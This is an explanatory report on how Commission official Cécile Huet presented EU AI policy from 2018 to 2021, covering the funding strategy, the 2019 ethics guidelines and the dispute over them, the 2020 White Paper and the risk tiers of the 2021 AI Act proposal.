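# Cécile Huet on "excellence and trust" in the European Commission's AI policy

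## Huet's role and the Commission's AI strategy, 2018 to April 2019

Cécile Huet is an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, and heads its unit that funds research in artificial intelligence and robotics. Since 2018 she has explained the Commission's AI policy to researchers, engineers and national officials. From 2020 on, her talks have divided that policy into "excellence", meaning money and support for European AI, and "trust", meaning rules to make AI safe and respectful of people's rights. An economic claim links the two: AI that people can trust will sell better, and so help European firms compete with foreign rivals. Her talks of 2018 and early 2019 predate this settled vocabulary, though most of its parts were already in use.

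### Career and post

Startup Luxembourg's speaker biography, *Cécile Huet*, gives the fullest account of Huet's career. She took a PhD at the University of Nice Sophia Antipolis, did postdoctoral research at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and worked on signal processing in industry. She has belonged to the Commission's robotics unit since its creation in 2004, through several changes of name. By about December 2017 she was its deputy head, and in that role she briefed prospective applicants on a €20 million call for proposals (Huet, 2017, *AI in Europe*). She signed *Robotics in the European AI Strategy* (Huet, 2021) as acting head in October 2021 and later became head. Since 2024 the unit has belonged to the AI Office, a new part of DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department.

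In AI policy, the Commission proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the ministers of the member states then amend and adopt, and it runs the EU's funding programmes. Huet works on the funding side. "My unit is in charge of the EU funding programme," she wrote of AI and robotics research in a 2024 conference profile, CILabs' *Cécile Huet*. The organisation chart on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists "Excellence in AI and Robotics" as one of six units, with separate ones for "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety". According to Startup Luxembourg, the unit's portfolio of projects is worth up to €800 million, and the unit has a central part in a €4 billion package for AI innovation that the Commission launched in January 2024.

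Funding and regulation were less separate in 2018. According to Knowledge4Innovation's biography of the unit's head at the time, *Juha Heikkilä*, the unit developed the Commission's AI policy as well as its activities. The AI Office still handles both funding and regulation. When its director, Lucilla Sioli, described the office's purpose in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, she began with Europe's capacity to develop AI rather than with enforcement (*Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*). Still, when Huet talks about rules today, she is mostly presenting her colleagues' work.

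### Slides as evidence

Almost all the public material on these talks is slide decks, event agendas and short biographies. English-language searches turn up no recording, transcript or interview. Recordings in French may exist. Huet gave an online talk in French on 18 March 2026 about whether the EU is falling behind in AI, as part of the Jacques Delors Institute's *Debunking Webinar #3* (2026), but the event page has no video. The closest thing to a record of Huet in discussion is proceedings from the European Parliament on a roundtable about AI strategy, which she joined as deputy head. The published abstract names the participants but doesn't give their positions.

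Huet's slides do not show what she added aloud, which points she hurried past, or how she answered sceptical questions. Many of the lines come from Commission documents, sometimes word for word, and the same slides appear at several events. *Artificial Intelligence*, her mid-2019 presentation to a Finnish audience, repeats much of the material she had used the year before, and a Hungarian government site hosts a nearly identical deck by her. A line in one of these decks is therefore good evidence of what the Commission wanted people to hear, but weak evidence of Huet's personal opinion.

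### The strategy of April 2018

The early talks drew on the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018. This Communication, a non-binding policy paper that announces plans, started from a gap in private investment. The Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4-3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5-9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1-18.6 billion in North America. It warned that without more effort, the EU risked losing talent abroad and becoming a consumer of AI systems developed elsewhere.

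The Commission set three aims: to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and get companies and public bodies to use AI; to prepare for changes in work through education, retraining and social protection; and to establish an ethical and legal framework based on the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, technology firms, business associations and trade unions all received the Commission's paper fairly well. This may be because it promised investment to some groups and social protection to others, with hardly any new obligations. On law, the Commission promised only to monitor developments and review existing rules if necessary.

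The European Commission also made an economic case for values in a passage on data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was about to take effect, and the Commission called it a major step for building trust. It wrote that here the EU's "sustainable approach to technologies creates a competitive edge", but gave no figures to support this and no example of a firm that had benefited.

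### The talk at the NTNU conference

Huet was presenting the strategy within three months. On 18 July 2018 she spoke at a large AI research conference, and the programme for her session, IJCAI's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2018), advertised an account of the strategy and of the funding open to researchers. Her earliest surviving full slide deck is from a later event. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) hosts it online, undated. The preceding deck in the same folder, *AI research and innovation* by NTNU's pro-rector for research, Foss (2018), is marked Brussels, 26 November 2018, and the deck that opened the day, NTNU (2018), is titled "NTNU European Conference". Huet therefore very probably spoke in Brussels, not in Norway. The contents of her deck fit that date, since she still expected a plan with the member states "by end of 2018", and the plan came out on 7 December.

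In this deck Huet, in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the three aims side by side above a slogan, "AI for good and for all". The phrase adapts a line in the Communication about developing and using AI "for good and for all". Two lists came before it. Huet's European strengths were:

- a world-leading position in robotics
- strong industries and services, such as cars, healthcare and food
- a strong business-to-business market
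- excellent research centres
- industrial data

The challenges listed for Europe were to stay at the front of science and technology, get access to data, make AI usable for everyone, and cope with changing jobs and skills shortages. They also included acceptance, ethics, safety and liability, as well as Europe's scattered efforts and fierce international competition.

Ethics and public acceptance stand among the difficulties here. Nothing in the list of strengths mentions values, rights or trust, although the Communication had already described them as a competitive edge. In November 2018, at least on the slides, Huet's case for Europe rested on robots, factories and data. (The two decks from mid-2019 keep the slide of strengths and drop the slide of challenges.)

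Huet worked in a funding unit, and most of her talk was about funding, with about a dozen slides on it and three on ethics and law. She explained two instruments in some detail. The "AI-on-demand platform" was to be a central access point where a company could find algorithms, data, tools and people to help apply them. Digital Innovation Hubs were regional centres offering expertise, testing, training and help with finance, within "working distance" of any firm. She described the platform as the toolbox and the hubs as the distribution channel. In the Communication's example of how this might work, a small maker of metal car parts asks its regional hub how AI could improve production. Experts visit the factory, consult other hubs, propose a solution and install it, and the EU pays part of the cost. Huet said at least €500 million from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran to 2020,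 would go to the hubs.

This emphasis predated the strategy. In the 2017 briefing, Huet had named three problems: scattered scientific excellence, huge investment abroad and unexploited potential at home. She had offered the same platform as the remedy. The slides do not contain the words "trust" or "ethics", and they refer to ethical questions only through the abbreviation "ELSE aspects", in a line about a future research agenda.

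The three slides on ethics and law in the NTNU deck describe preparatory work, and Huet announced no law specific to AI. A High-Level Expert Group, whose independent members the Commission had appointed that year, would deliver ethical priorities by early 2019 and recommendations on policy and investment by mid-2019. Anyone could join the European AI Alliance, an online forum, and comment. The Commission was also studying how product liability law applied to new technology, how automated decisions could discriminate, and who owns works that an AI system creates.

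### What the investment targets meant

One slide, headed "EU investments in AI", shows two figures that measure different things but doesn't label the difference. The first, €1.5 billion for 2018-20, is the Commission's own spending through Horizon 2020. This is about €500 million a year, which the Commission described as an increase of around 70%. The second is a goal for the years after 2020, to raise investment from €4-5 billion a year to €20 billion a year. It includes all AI investment in the EU by companies, national governments and the Commission.

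The Communication also has an intermediate step that Huet left out. Total investment was to reach at least €20 billion "by the end of 2020", and then more than €20 billion per year over the following decade. The Commission's figure of about €7 billion a year from 2018 to 2020 shows that the first €20 billion is a three-year total. Annual investment would have to grow by roughly 40 to 75% to rise from €4-5 billion to €7 billion, then nearly triple to reach €20 billion.

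The Commission controlled very little of this money. Its €1.5 billion was 7.5% of the first €20 billion. It expected existing partnerships with industry to add €2.5 billion, and hoped to attract at least €500 million more through an investment fund. The rest depended on member states and companies making what it called "similar investment efforts". France alone had just announced €1.5 billion over five years.

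The baseline is also uncertain, because nobody had counted what Europe spent on AI. The Commission took the share of AI in its own research budget for information technology, around 13%, and assumed a similar share for governments and businesses. Most of the resulting estimate was business spending, at about €4 billion. The Commission noted that the estimate agreed with recent findings by the consultancy McKinsey. But a four- to fivefold increase over an extrapolated figure is hard to check, so the target is better read as a statement of ambition.

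### The Coordinated Plan

Since so much depended on national governments, the Commission needed an agreement with them. In April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the remaining member states joined later. The Commission built on that declaration in its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 December 2018. According to the plan, the heads of government had endorsed the idea in June.

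The European Commission's press release *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018) lists investment, data, talent and trust as the four areas for joint action. These map loosely onto the three aims of April. Data becomes a separate area, talent covers part of the concern with jobs and skills, and "trust" replaces the "ethical and legal framework". In remarks carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles under the same title as the press release, Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, repeated the target of at least €20 billion in private and public money by the end of 2020. In an annex to the plan, the Commission stated its ambition for Europe to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". The phrase now combined technical leadership and ethics, with no explanation of how one would help the other.

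### The ETSI summit of 4 April 2019

Four months later Huet addressed a more specialised audience at an AI summit held by ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI writes technical standards, which are shared specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a common level of safety. Manufacturers, telecoms companies, regulators and standards bodies attended the summit. The agenda lists a twenty-minute talk by Huet, "AI strategy for Europe", in the opening session (ETSI, 2019).

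In *Artificial Intelligence for Europe & links to standardisation*, Huet picked out for this audience what the Commission had written about standards. According to one slide, work on safety standards, and support for them in European and international standards bodies, will help give EU firms "a competitive advantage" and will raise consumers' trust.

The sentence is copied from the Commission's April 2018 Communication. Huet assembled the slide from separate parts of that document, though it reads as one continuous argument. The opening line, on testing AI products, comes from a section about funding for test sites. The lines on safety standards come from a passage on product safety and liability, eight pages later. The last line, on interoperability and consumer choice, was a footnote.

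The claim is also limited to safety standards for products, like those that already cover machinery, medical devices and toys, and to the promotion of those standards in European and international bodies. This might favour European firms, because if the rest of the world adopts a standard that they helped to write and already meet, only their competitors have to adapt. However, the Commission did not explain this and cited no evidence. It listed consumer trust and the advantage as separate benefits, without saying that one produces the other. The text does not make the further argument that ethical AI in general wins customers.

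Elsewhere in the deck, standards serve more modest purposes. Most of the passages that Huet quoted from the Coordinated Plan concern data formats and interfaces that would allow a hospital's records or a city's traffic data to be combined with others. Only one connects standards with public attitudes, a line on how joint international standards will help the "deployment and acceptance" of AI. Her opening slide does list "Trust & Data" among the challenges. The Communication refers to a "solid body of standards" for AI-enabled devices, but Huet was advertising a €60,000 study, with a deadline the next day, to find gaps in the safety standards for autonomous robots.

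The audience disagreed about whether AI needs special standards. ETSI's summary of the day, *Sessions' Summary & Closing remarks* (2019), records the view from the manufacturing session that AI needs no special standards and should not be treated differently from other technologies. It also records calls from the afternoon session on challenges for minimum standards, a framework for trustworthy AI and "certification of AI". Its only line on EU policy lists the expert group, the AI Alliance, the Coordinated Plan and the Digital Europe funding programme. The summary does not mention the competitive advantage.

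Huet also devoted a slide to the High-Level Expert Group, which had published draft ethics guidelines for consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft listed standardisation and certification among the methods for achieving trustworthy AI, and Huet marked the slide "impact on standards". She told the summit that the updated text was due "next week".

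## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and how Huet presented them

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019, four days after Huet promised them at the ETSI summit. By the summer she was using their terms in her talks.

### The expert group and its draft

The High-Level Expert Group first met in June 2018. Its 52 members included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Metzinger (2019) writes in *AI at the service of society* that 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and that only four of the 52 were philosophers.

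Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group's work at DG CNECT, gives the fullest account of the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She explains that general principles for AI were already plentiful and that the Commission wanted something engineers and managers could apply. This was one reason to include companies in the group, since they would have to apply the guidelines. The group had nine months, and under its rules it had to adopt documents by consensus if possible.

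The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for consultation that December, gave trustworthy AI two components: an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. It then set out five principles and ten requirements. More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks. The group met officials from the member states on 22 January 2019. According to the European Commission's *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*, the officials welcomed the draft but wanted to know more about its non-binding status and how it related to existing law.

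Many commenters similarly worried that the draft blurred the line between ethics and law, so that a company might treat legal duties as optional good conduct. The group appointed a small legal task force to review the text and made lawfulness a separate component. It also added a section on trade-offs, because commenters had asked what to do when two principles conflict. On other matters, commenters disagreed. Some found the tone too negative about AI, and others found it too optimistic.

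The group dropped one of the five principles, "beneficence" (do good), which Smuha counts among the most controversial points. It also cut the requirements from ten to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, human autonomy with human oversight, and accessible design with non-discrimination. The only new heading was societal and environmental well-being.

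### From three components to a list of questions

In the final text, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group included robustness because a well-meant system can still do damage if it fails. It then drew four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how a system reaches its decisions.

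Seven requirements put these principles into more practical terms. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them roughly as follows:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people should be able to make informed choices when they use a system, and someone should supervise it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** a system should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
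- **Privacy and data governance:** developers should protect personal data, check the quality of the data they use and control who has access to it.
- **Transparency:** developers should make decisions traceable, explain them in terms that suit the person concerned, and let people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom a system affects.
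- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers should consider the effects on society, future generations and the environment.
- **Accountability:** auditors should be able to examine a system, and people whom it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

The last step is an assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement for the people who build or use AI.

Respect for human autonomy shows how the steps connect. The principle alone gives a programmer little to work with, so the group turned it into the requirement of human agency and oversight, which it divided into the topics of fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online guide, reproduces the questions from the 2019 list. The first question under fundamental rights is whether the developer carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of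 whose rights the system might harm and how.

A bank building a system to screen loan applications, for example, would have to study whether the system might treat some applicants unfairly or leave them with no way to contest a refusal. When asked whether it has done this, the bank can answer yes or no and produce the study as proof. This is an improvement on "respect human autonomy" because it is easier to check. But the answer shows only that a study exists, and the bank still has to decide for itself how much harm is too much.

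In *No red lines*, a critical article based on interviews with members of the group, Klöver and Fanta called the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. They also noted that the group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives, but that researchers did not yet have a satisfactory way to provide one for many systems.

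### A voluntary text with the Commission's backing

A group of independent experts wrote the guidelines, which were voluntary, with no penalties for ignoring them. The group assumed that readers already obeyed the law, so it largely set aside the "lawful" component and concentrated on the ethical and robust ones. It warned that completing the assessment list is "not evidence of legal compliance".

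On the day the guidelines appeared, the European Commission published a Communication about them, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2019)168). Smuha points out that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and rarely publishes a Communication about their reports, which requires the agreement of all its departments. The Communication supported the seven requirements, encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them, and confirmed that the guidelines created no new legal obligations. It also argued that the guidelines would give European AI companies a competitive advantage.

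The Commission added that the strictness of supervision should depend on what is at stake. Its example was that an AI application that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses a cancer. The seven requirements apply to both, but the book recommender could be supervised less strictly.

### Huet's talk in mid-2019

Huet presented the guidelines that summer in a training talk for national funding contacts, who help applicants in their own countries seek EU money. This probably explains the Finnish and Hungarian copies of the deck. The talk dates from around the end of June, because Huet lists the presentation of the group's recommendations on 26 June as a coming step, but the deck already contains their main points.

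Most of the deck is about funding, and the "Ethics Framework" comes last. Huet summarised the guidelines on one slide, which has the four principles, the seven requirements and the assessment list, whose purpose she gave as "Operationalise the requirements". The slide omits the three components, so her audience could not have learned from it that trustworthy AI was supposed to be lawful as well as ethical. The words "voluntary" and "non-binding" do not appear in the deck either. She may have covered both points aloud.

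The slide's heading, "Building Trust in Human-Centric AI (COM(2019)168)", is the title and number of the Commission's Communication, which makes the whole framework look like Commission policy. That is fair for the seven requirements, which the Commission had endorsed. The four principles come from the expert group's own text, and the Communication does not list them. An earlier slide names the expert group as the source of the guidelines, so Huet was not hiding their origin. But people whose job is to pass on Commission policy probably gave more weight to the document number than to the name of an advisory group.

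The slide ends with an invitation, "BE PART OF IT!", to register for a pilot of the assessment list. Another slide explains that participants register, test the list, and give feedback through an online survey. In Huet's timetable, the Commission would gather feedback from July to December 2019, a revised list would follow in 2020, and the Commission would "then decide on Next Steps". The timetable does not mention legislation.

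The group's second document, the policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019, had more to do with law. Barry O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, lists all 33 recommendations in *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, ranging from redesigning school education to funding basic research. In the Finnish version of the deck, Huet reduced them to eleven "Key Take-Aways", two of which matter most for the later history of EU policy. One was to "Secure a Single European Market for Trustworthy AI", in which a company could sell in every member state by meeting one common set of rules instead of 27 or 28 national ones. The other was a "risk-based governance approach", with heavier duties where AI could do more harm, much like the Commission's comparison of the book and the cancer diagnosis. In the Hungarian version, Huet showed only the chapter headings of the recommendations, which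 include neither idea.

Huet summarizes the legal part mildly, as "an appropriate regulatory framework". According to Smuha, the group had asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the most worrying uses of AI. It had also asked the Commission to consider making traceability, audits and checks before launch compulsory for systems with a significant impact on human lives. The funding contacts would have had to open the document to learn that the experts who wrote the voluntary guidelines were also suggesting new law.

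### The pilot and the revised list of 2020

The group had planned to test the assessment list on a few real cases before publishing it, but the deadline left no time. It instead proposed a public trial, which became the pilot that Huet was advertising, and the Commission agreed.

The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the start, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* gives the final number of participants as over 350. They could fill in a survey or post examples of good practice on the AI Alliance forum. The group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, according to DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*. Participants were volunteers, so companies with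 no interest in ethics probably had little influence on the result.

The feedback fell under four headings: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and good practice. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes the changes in the revised list, which the group presented on 17 July 2020. The new list is shorter, has fewer overlaps and fewer vague adjectives, and lets users skip questions that do not apply to them. It also separates legal obligations from recommendations, addressing a confusion that commenters had complained about since the first draft.

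The seven requirements stayed the same, but the fundamental rights assessment, which was a question under human agency in the 2019 list, comes before everything else in the new version, as Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) shows. Some of the other questions are demanding. Under accountability, an organisation has to consider whether independent third parties can audit its system.

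The group also released a web version, which produces a chart of how well a system meets each requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* states that the chart is based entirely on the organisation's own answers and is only meant to help it find weaknesses. No outsider checks the answers. The pilot made the list easier to use but did not test whether using it makes AI systems safer or fairer.

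### The dispute over "ethics washing"

The harshest public criticism came from Metzinger, a member of the group. He used the term "ethics washing" for organising ethical debates to delay, prevent or replace regulation, and he thought the guidelines were an example. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also rejected their central term, "trustworthy AI", on the grounds that only people can be trustworthy. The group had partly addressed this objection by adding a paragraph to the final text that applies the term to the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself.

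Metzinger's main evidence concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had assigned him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. The text describes several of the same topics as "critical concerns" that need careful thought.

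Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for technology companies, had made sure the term was deleted. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Pachl also objected to the group's make-up. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as industry, including lobby associations as well as companies.

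Despite this, Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he still thought that Europe was right to insist on ethical standards, but he objected to what the group had done with the idea. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

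Smuha answered both parts of the criticism. She responded to the concern about industry's weight by arguing that consensus prevented any one camp from imposing its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did. She added that members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society on the most controversial points.

The critics' own account gives some support to the last point. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or far more intelligent than people. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. It ended up as a footnote. The argument from consensus is weaker. A consensus rule stops a minority from forcing words into a text but makes it easier for one to keep words out, which Metzinger says happened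 to the red lines. The lack of dissents doesn't prove much either, since Metzinger signed the document and then attacked it in a newspaper.

The final text contains one firm instruction, that developers should not go ahead with a system "in that form" if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles. But this doesn't prohibit any specific use, and it leaves the decision to the developer, who has the most to lose by stopping. On this point, Metzinger seems right that the group softened the text.

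Smuha's reply to the charge of avoiding regulation is stronger. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so complaints about their status should have gone to the Commission. EU law already covered many uses of AI, and nobody had ruled out further regulation. The same group, including its industry members, later recommended that the Commission consider binding rules. In the summer of 2019, while the pilot was still running, the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. If anyone in the group hoped that a voluntary code would hold off legislation, it did not do so for long. According to Klöver and Fanta, though, work on the guidelines did delay the group's own discussion of legislation. The group broke off that discussion in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and had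 not resumed it when they came out.

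## The 2020 White Paper and the two ecosystems in Huet's talks, 2020 to 2022

Von der Leyen's Commission published the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence: A European approach to excellence and trust* on 19 February 2020, instead of proposing an AI law in its first 100 days. A White Paper sets out policy options and invites comments before anyone drafts legislation. Huet's later vocabulary comes from this one, in which the Commission called the funding side an "ecosystem of excellence" and the possible new rules, mainly for high-risk uses, an "ecosystem of trust".

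The Commission expected the rules to help AI spread. It wrote that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills, but cited no evidence for this. It also called the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself", so its case for rules did not rest entirely on increasing uptake.

### What the Commission wanted to fund

The Commission promised to revise the Coordinated Plan by the end of 2020. Its other main actions for excellence were:

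- **Research centres:** it would support centres for AI research and testing. It also wanted a "lighthouse centre" to coordinate Europe's scattered institutes, none of which it considered large enough to compete with the world's best.
- **Skills:** networks of universities would recruit leading professors and offer master's degrees in AI.
- **Small firms:** every member state would have at least one Digital Innovation Hub that specialised in AI, and a €100 million pilot scheme would invest in companies developing it.
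- **Industry:** a new public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics would give companies a say in the research agenda and ask them to share the cost.
- **Public services:** after talks with healthcare providers and other public bodies, an "Adopt AI programme" would help them buy AI systems.

Much of this continued the 2018 strategy, including the hubs Huet had promoted in her NTNU talk. The Commission also suggested turning the expert group's assessment list into a "curriculum" for AI developers, which would have made the 2019 guidelines part of the training it funded.

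### The two-part test for high risk

EU laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety already applied to AI, but the Commission argued that they were hard to enforce when nobody could tell how a system had reached a decision. General safety law also covered products but not services, and focused on risks present at the time of sale, although software can change afterwards. The case for legislation also drew on feedback from the assessment list's pilot, the voluntary trial that Huet had advertised in 2019. According to that feedback, existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

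The Commission wanted to limit new duties to high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk only if it was in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use was also risky. Healthcare would probably qualify, but a hospital's appointment system would be exempt because a fault in it would not normally do serious harm.

Recruitment, which Huet later used as an example of high risk, fits this test badly. Employers in every sector hire people, so a list of sectors might cover a program that ranks job applications when a hospital uses it but miss it when a supermarket does. The Commission therefore made an exception so that AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk. It made another for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. These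 exceptions suggest that the sector where AI is used is a poor guide to whether it threatens people's rights.

Under the 2019 guidelines, the developer of the ranking program could work through the assessment list or ignore it. Under the White Paper's plan, the developer would have to train the program on data that adequately represented women and ethnic minorities, and keep records of the data and of how it built and tested the program. It would also have to give employers clear information about the program's limits and expected accuracy. The program would have to give reproducible results and handle errors.

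The Commission also proposed to require human oversight but left its form open. In one of its examples, a person must approve the refusal of a welfare benefit before it takes effect. In another, a computer rejects a credit card application immediately and a person can review the decision later. The Commission did not say which form of oversight a rejected job applicant should get.

Before the program went on sale, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. This could include inspecting its algorithms and training data, and a program that failed might need retraining. The Commission suggested giving the task to "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states appoint to inspect products. Developers of lower-risk AI could volunteer to meet the same or similar requirements in return for a quality label. The requirements would then bind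 anyone who used the label.

### The consultation

The consultation closed on 14 June 2020. The Commission published the first results on 17 July, the day it welcomed the expert group's revised assessment list, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (April 2021) reports 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 152 from academic and research institutions. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a figure of over 1,250, which includes position papers sent separately.

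A large majority of respondents saw gaps in the law or wanted new legislation, and most favoured rules that varied with risk. Several warned against overregulation. Respondents rated skills as the most important measure for excellence, followed by research and then partnerships with industry, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*. Respondents chose to take part, so the results reflect the views of interested organisations better than public opinion.

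Some critics objected to the Commission's aims. SHERPA (2020), a research consortium, advised caution with the word "trust" and wanted protection from harm to be the primary objective. The Open Society European Policy Institute's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that the uptake of AI should not be a goal in itself, especially in the public sector. It said public bodies should use AI only where its benefits are proven, and with safeguards. The Commission had written that hospitals and public administrations should "rapidly begin to deploy" AI.

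The Commission partly accepted this criticism. Its proposed law classified many public uses as high-risk, including systems that help decide on welfare benefits and asylum applications. But it also said that public administration would benefit from "a wider use of compliant and safe AI systems", and its revised Coordinated Plan has a chapter on making the public sector "a trailblazer for using AI". Any such system a welfare office used would have to meet the law's requirements, but the office would not have to show that the system did the job better than its staff.

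### The four risk levels of 2021

The proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, replaced the two-part test. A European Commission web page about it names four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the law would ban these uses. They include general scoring of citizens by public authorities, and subliminal techniques that are likely to cause harm.
- **High risk:** companies could sell these systems if they met the requirements and passed a conformity assessment.
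- **Limited risk:** people would have to know that they were dealing with AI, for example when they talk to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** the law would add no duties.

(The proposal's own memorandum combines the last two levels.)

AI could count as high-risk either because it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its purpose appeared on a list in Annex III of the law. That list still groups purposes by area, so the sector test partly remained. But employment is now its own area, and recruitment no longer needs an exception. Regulating for Globalization's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) quotes the entry, which covers AI for advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates. The adopted law also classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's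 *Recital 57* shows.

The top level of the proposed law included part of what Metzinger had argued for unsuccessfully in the expert group. The European Commission proposed banning the scoring of citizens by the state, which was on his list of red lines. It also proposed banning police use of live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions, such as searching for missing children. For AI that conceals what it is, the Commission proposed a disclosure requirement instead of a ban. The law would not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons.

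### From the seven requirements to legal duties

The Commission derived its high-risk requirements from the 2019 guidelines, but not all of the guidelines became binding:

| 2019 requirement | Binding duty for high-risk AI in the 2021 proposal | Left to other laws or voluntary action |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People in charge can understand, override and stop the system | Little |
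| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Relevant and representative data | Privacy, already covered by data protection law |
| Transparency | Documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the organisation using the system | Explaining a decision to the person affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Data suited to the people on whom the system is used, with checks for bias | Accessibility, participation of affected groups, diverse development teams |
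| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Quality management, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents | Compensation, and outside audits for most systems on the Annex III list |

Societal and environmental well-being is the one requirement with no binding counterpart. The Commission had already moved it out of the regulatory part of the White Paper and suggested that the Coordinated Plan could take it up. The proposal let companies include environmental commitments in voluntary codes of conduct. These codes replaced the White Paper's quality label, which would have bound those who adopted it.

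The law defines the "user" as the organisation that operates a system, so an employer that operates the ranking program is entitled to instructions that help it interpret the scores. A rejected applicant is not a user and gets no explanation under the transparency duty.

The developer would assess the program itself, with no independent inspection required, register it in a public EU database and attach the CE mark, which products such as toys already carry. Among the systems on the Annex III list, only those for remote biometric identification would need checking by an independent notified body. Relying on self-assessment was a large retreat from the White Paper, where the Commission had praised independent assessment for its objectivity. In the consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement had preferred self-assessment combined with checks after sale. Business associations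 especially favoured this approach.

In *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Trade Union Confederation objected that the planned assessments would lack neutrality and argued that an authorised third party should assess AI used in employment. Kelly-Lyth, in *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management*, also names the lack of external supervision as a concern.

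The European Commission had explained in the proposal that inspectors had long experience of product safety, but expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and relied on national authorities to catch problems later. The shortage was probably real, but the Commission still required outside assessment for facial recognition, so leaving out recruitment also reflected its priorities. The Commission estimated that supervision would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state. In a country near the lower end, a developer that assessed its own program carelessly would have had little reason to expect an inspection.

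### National strategies, June 2021

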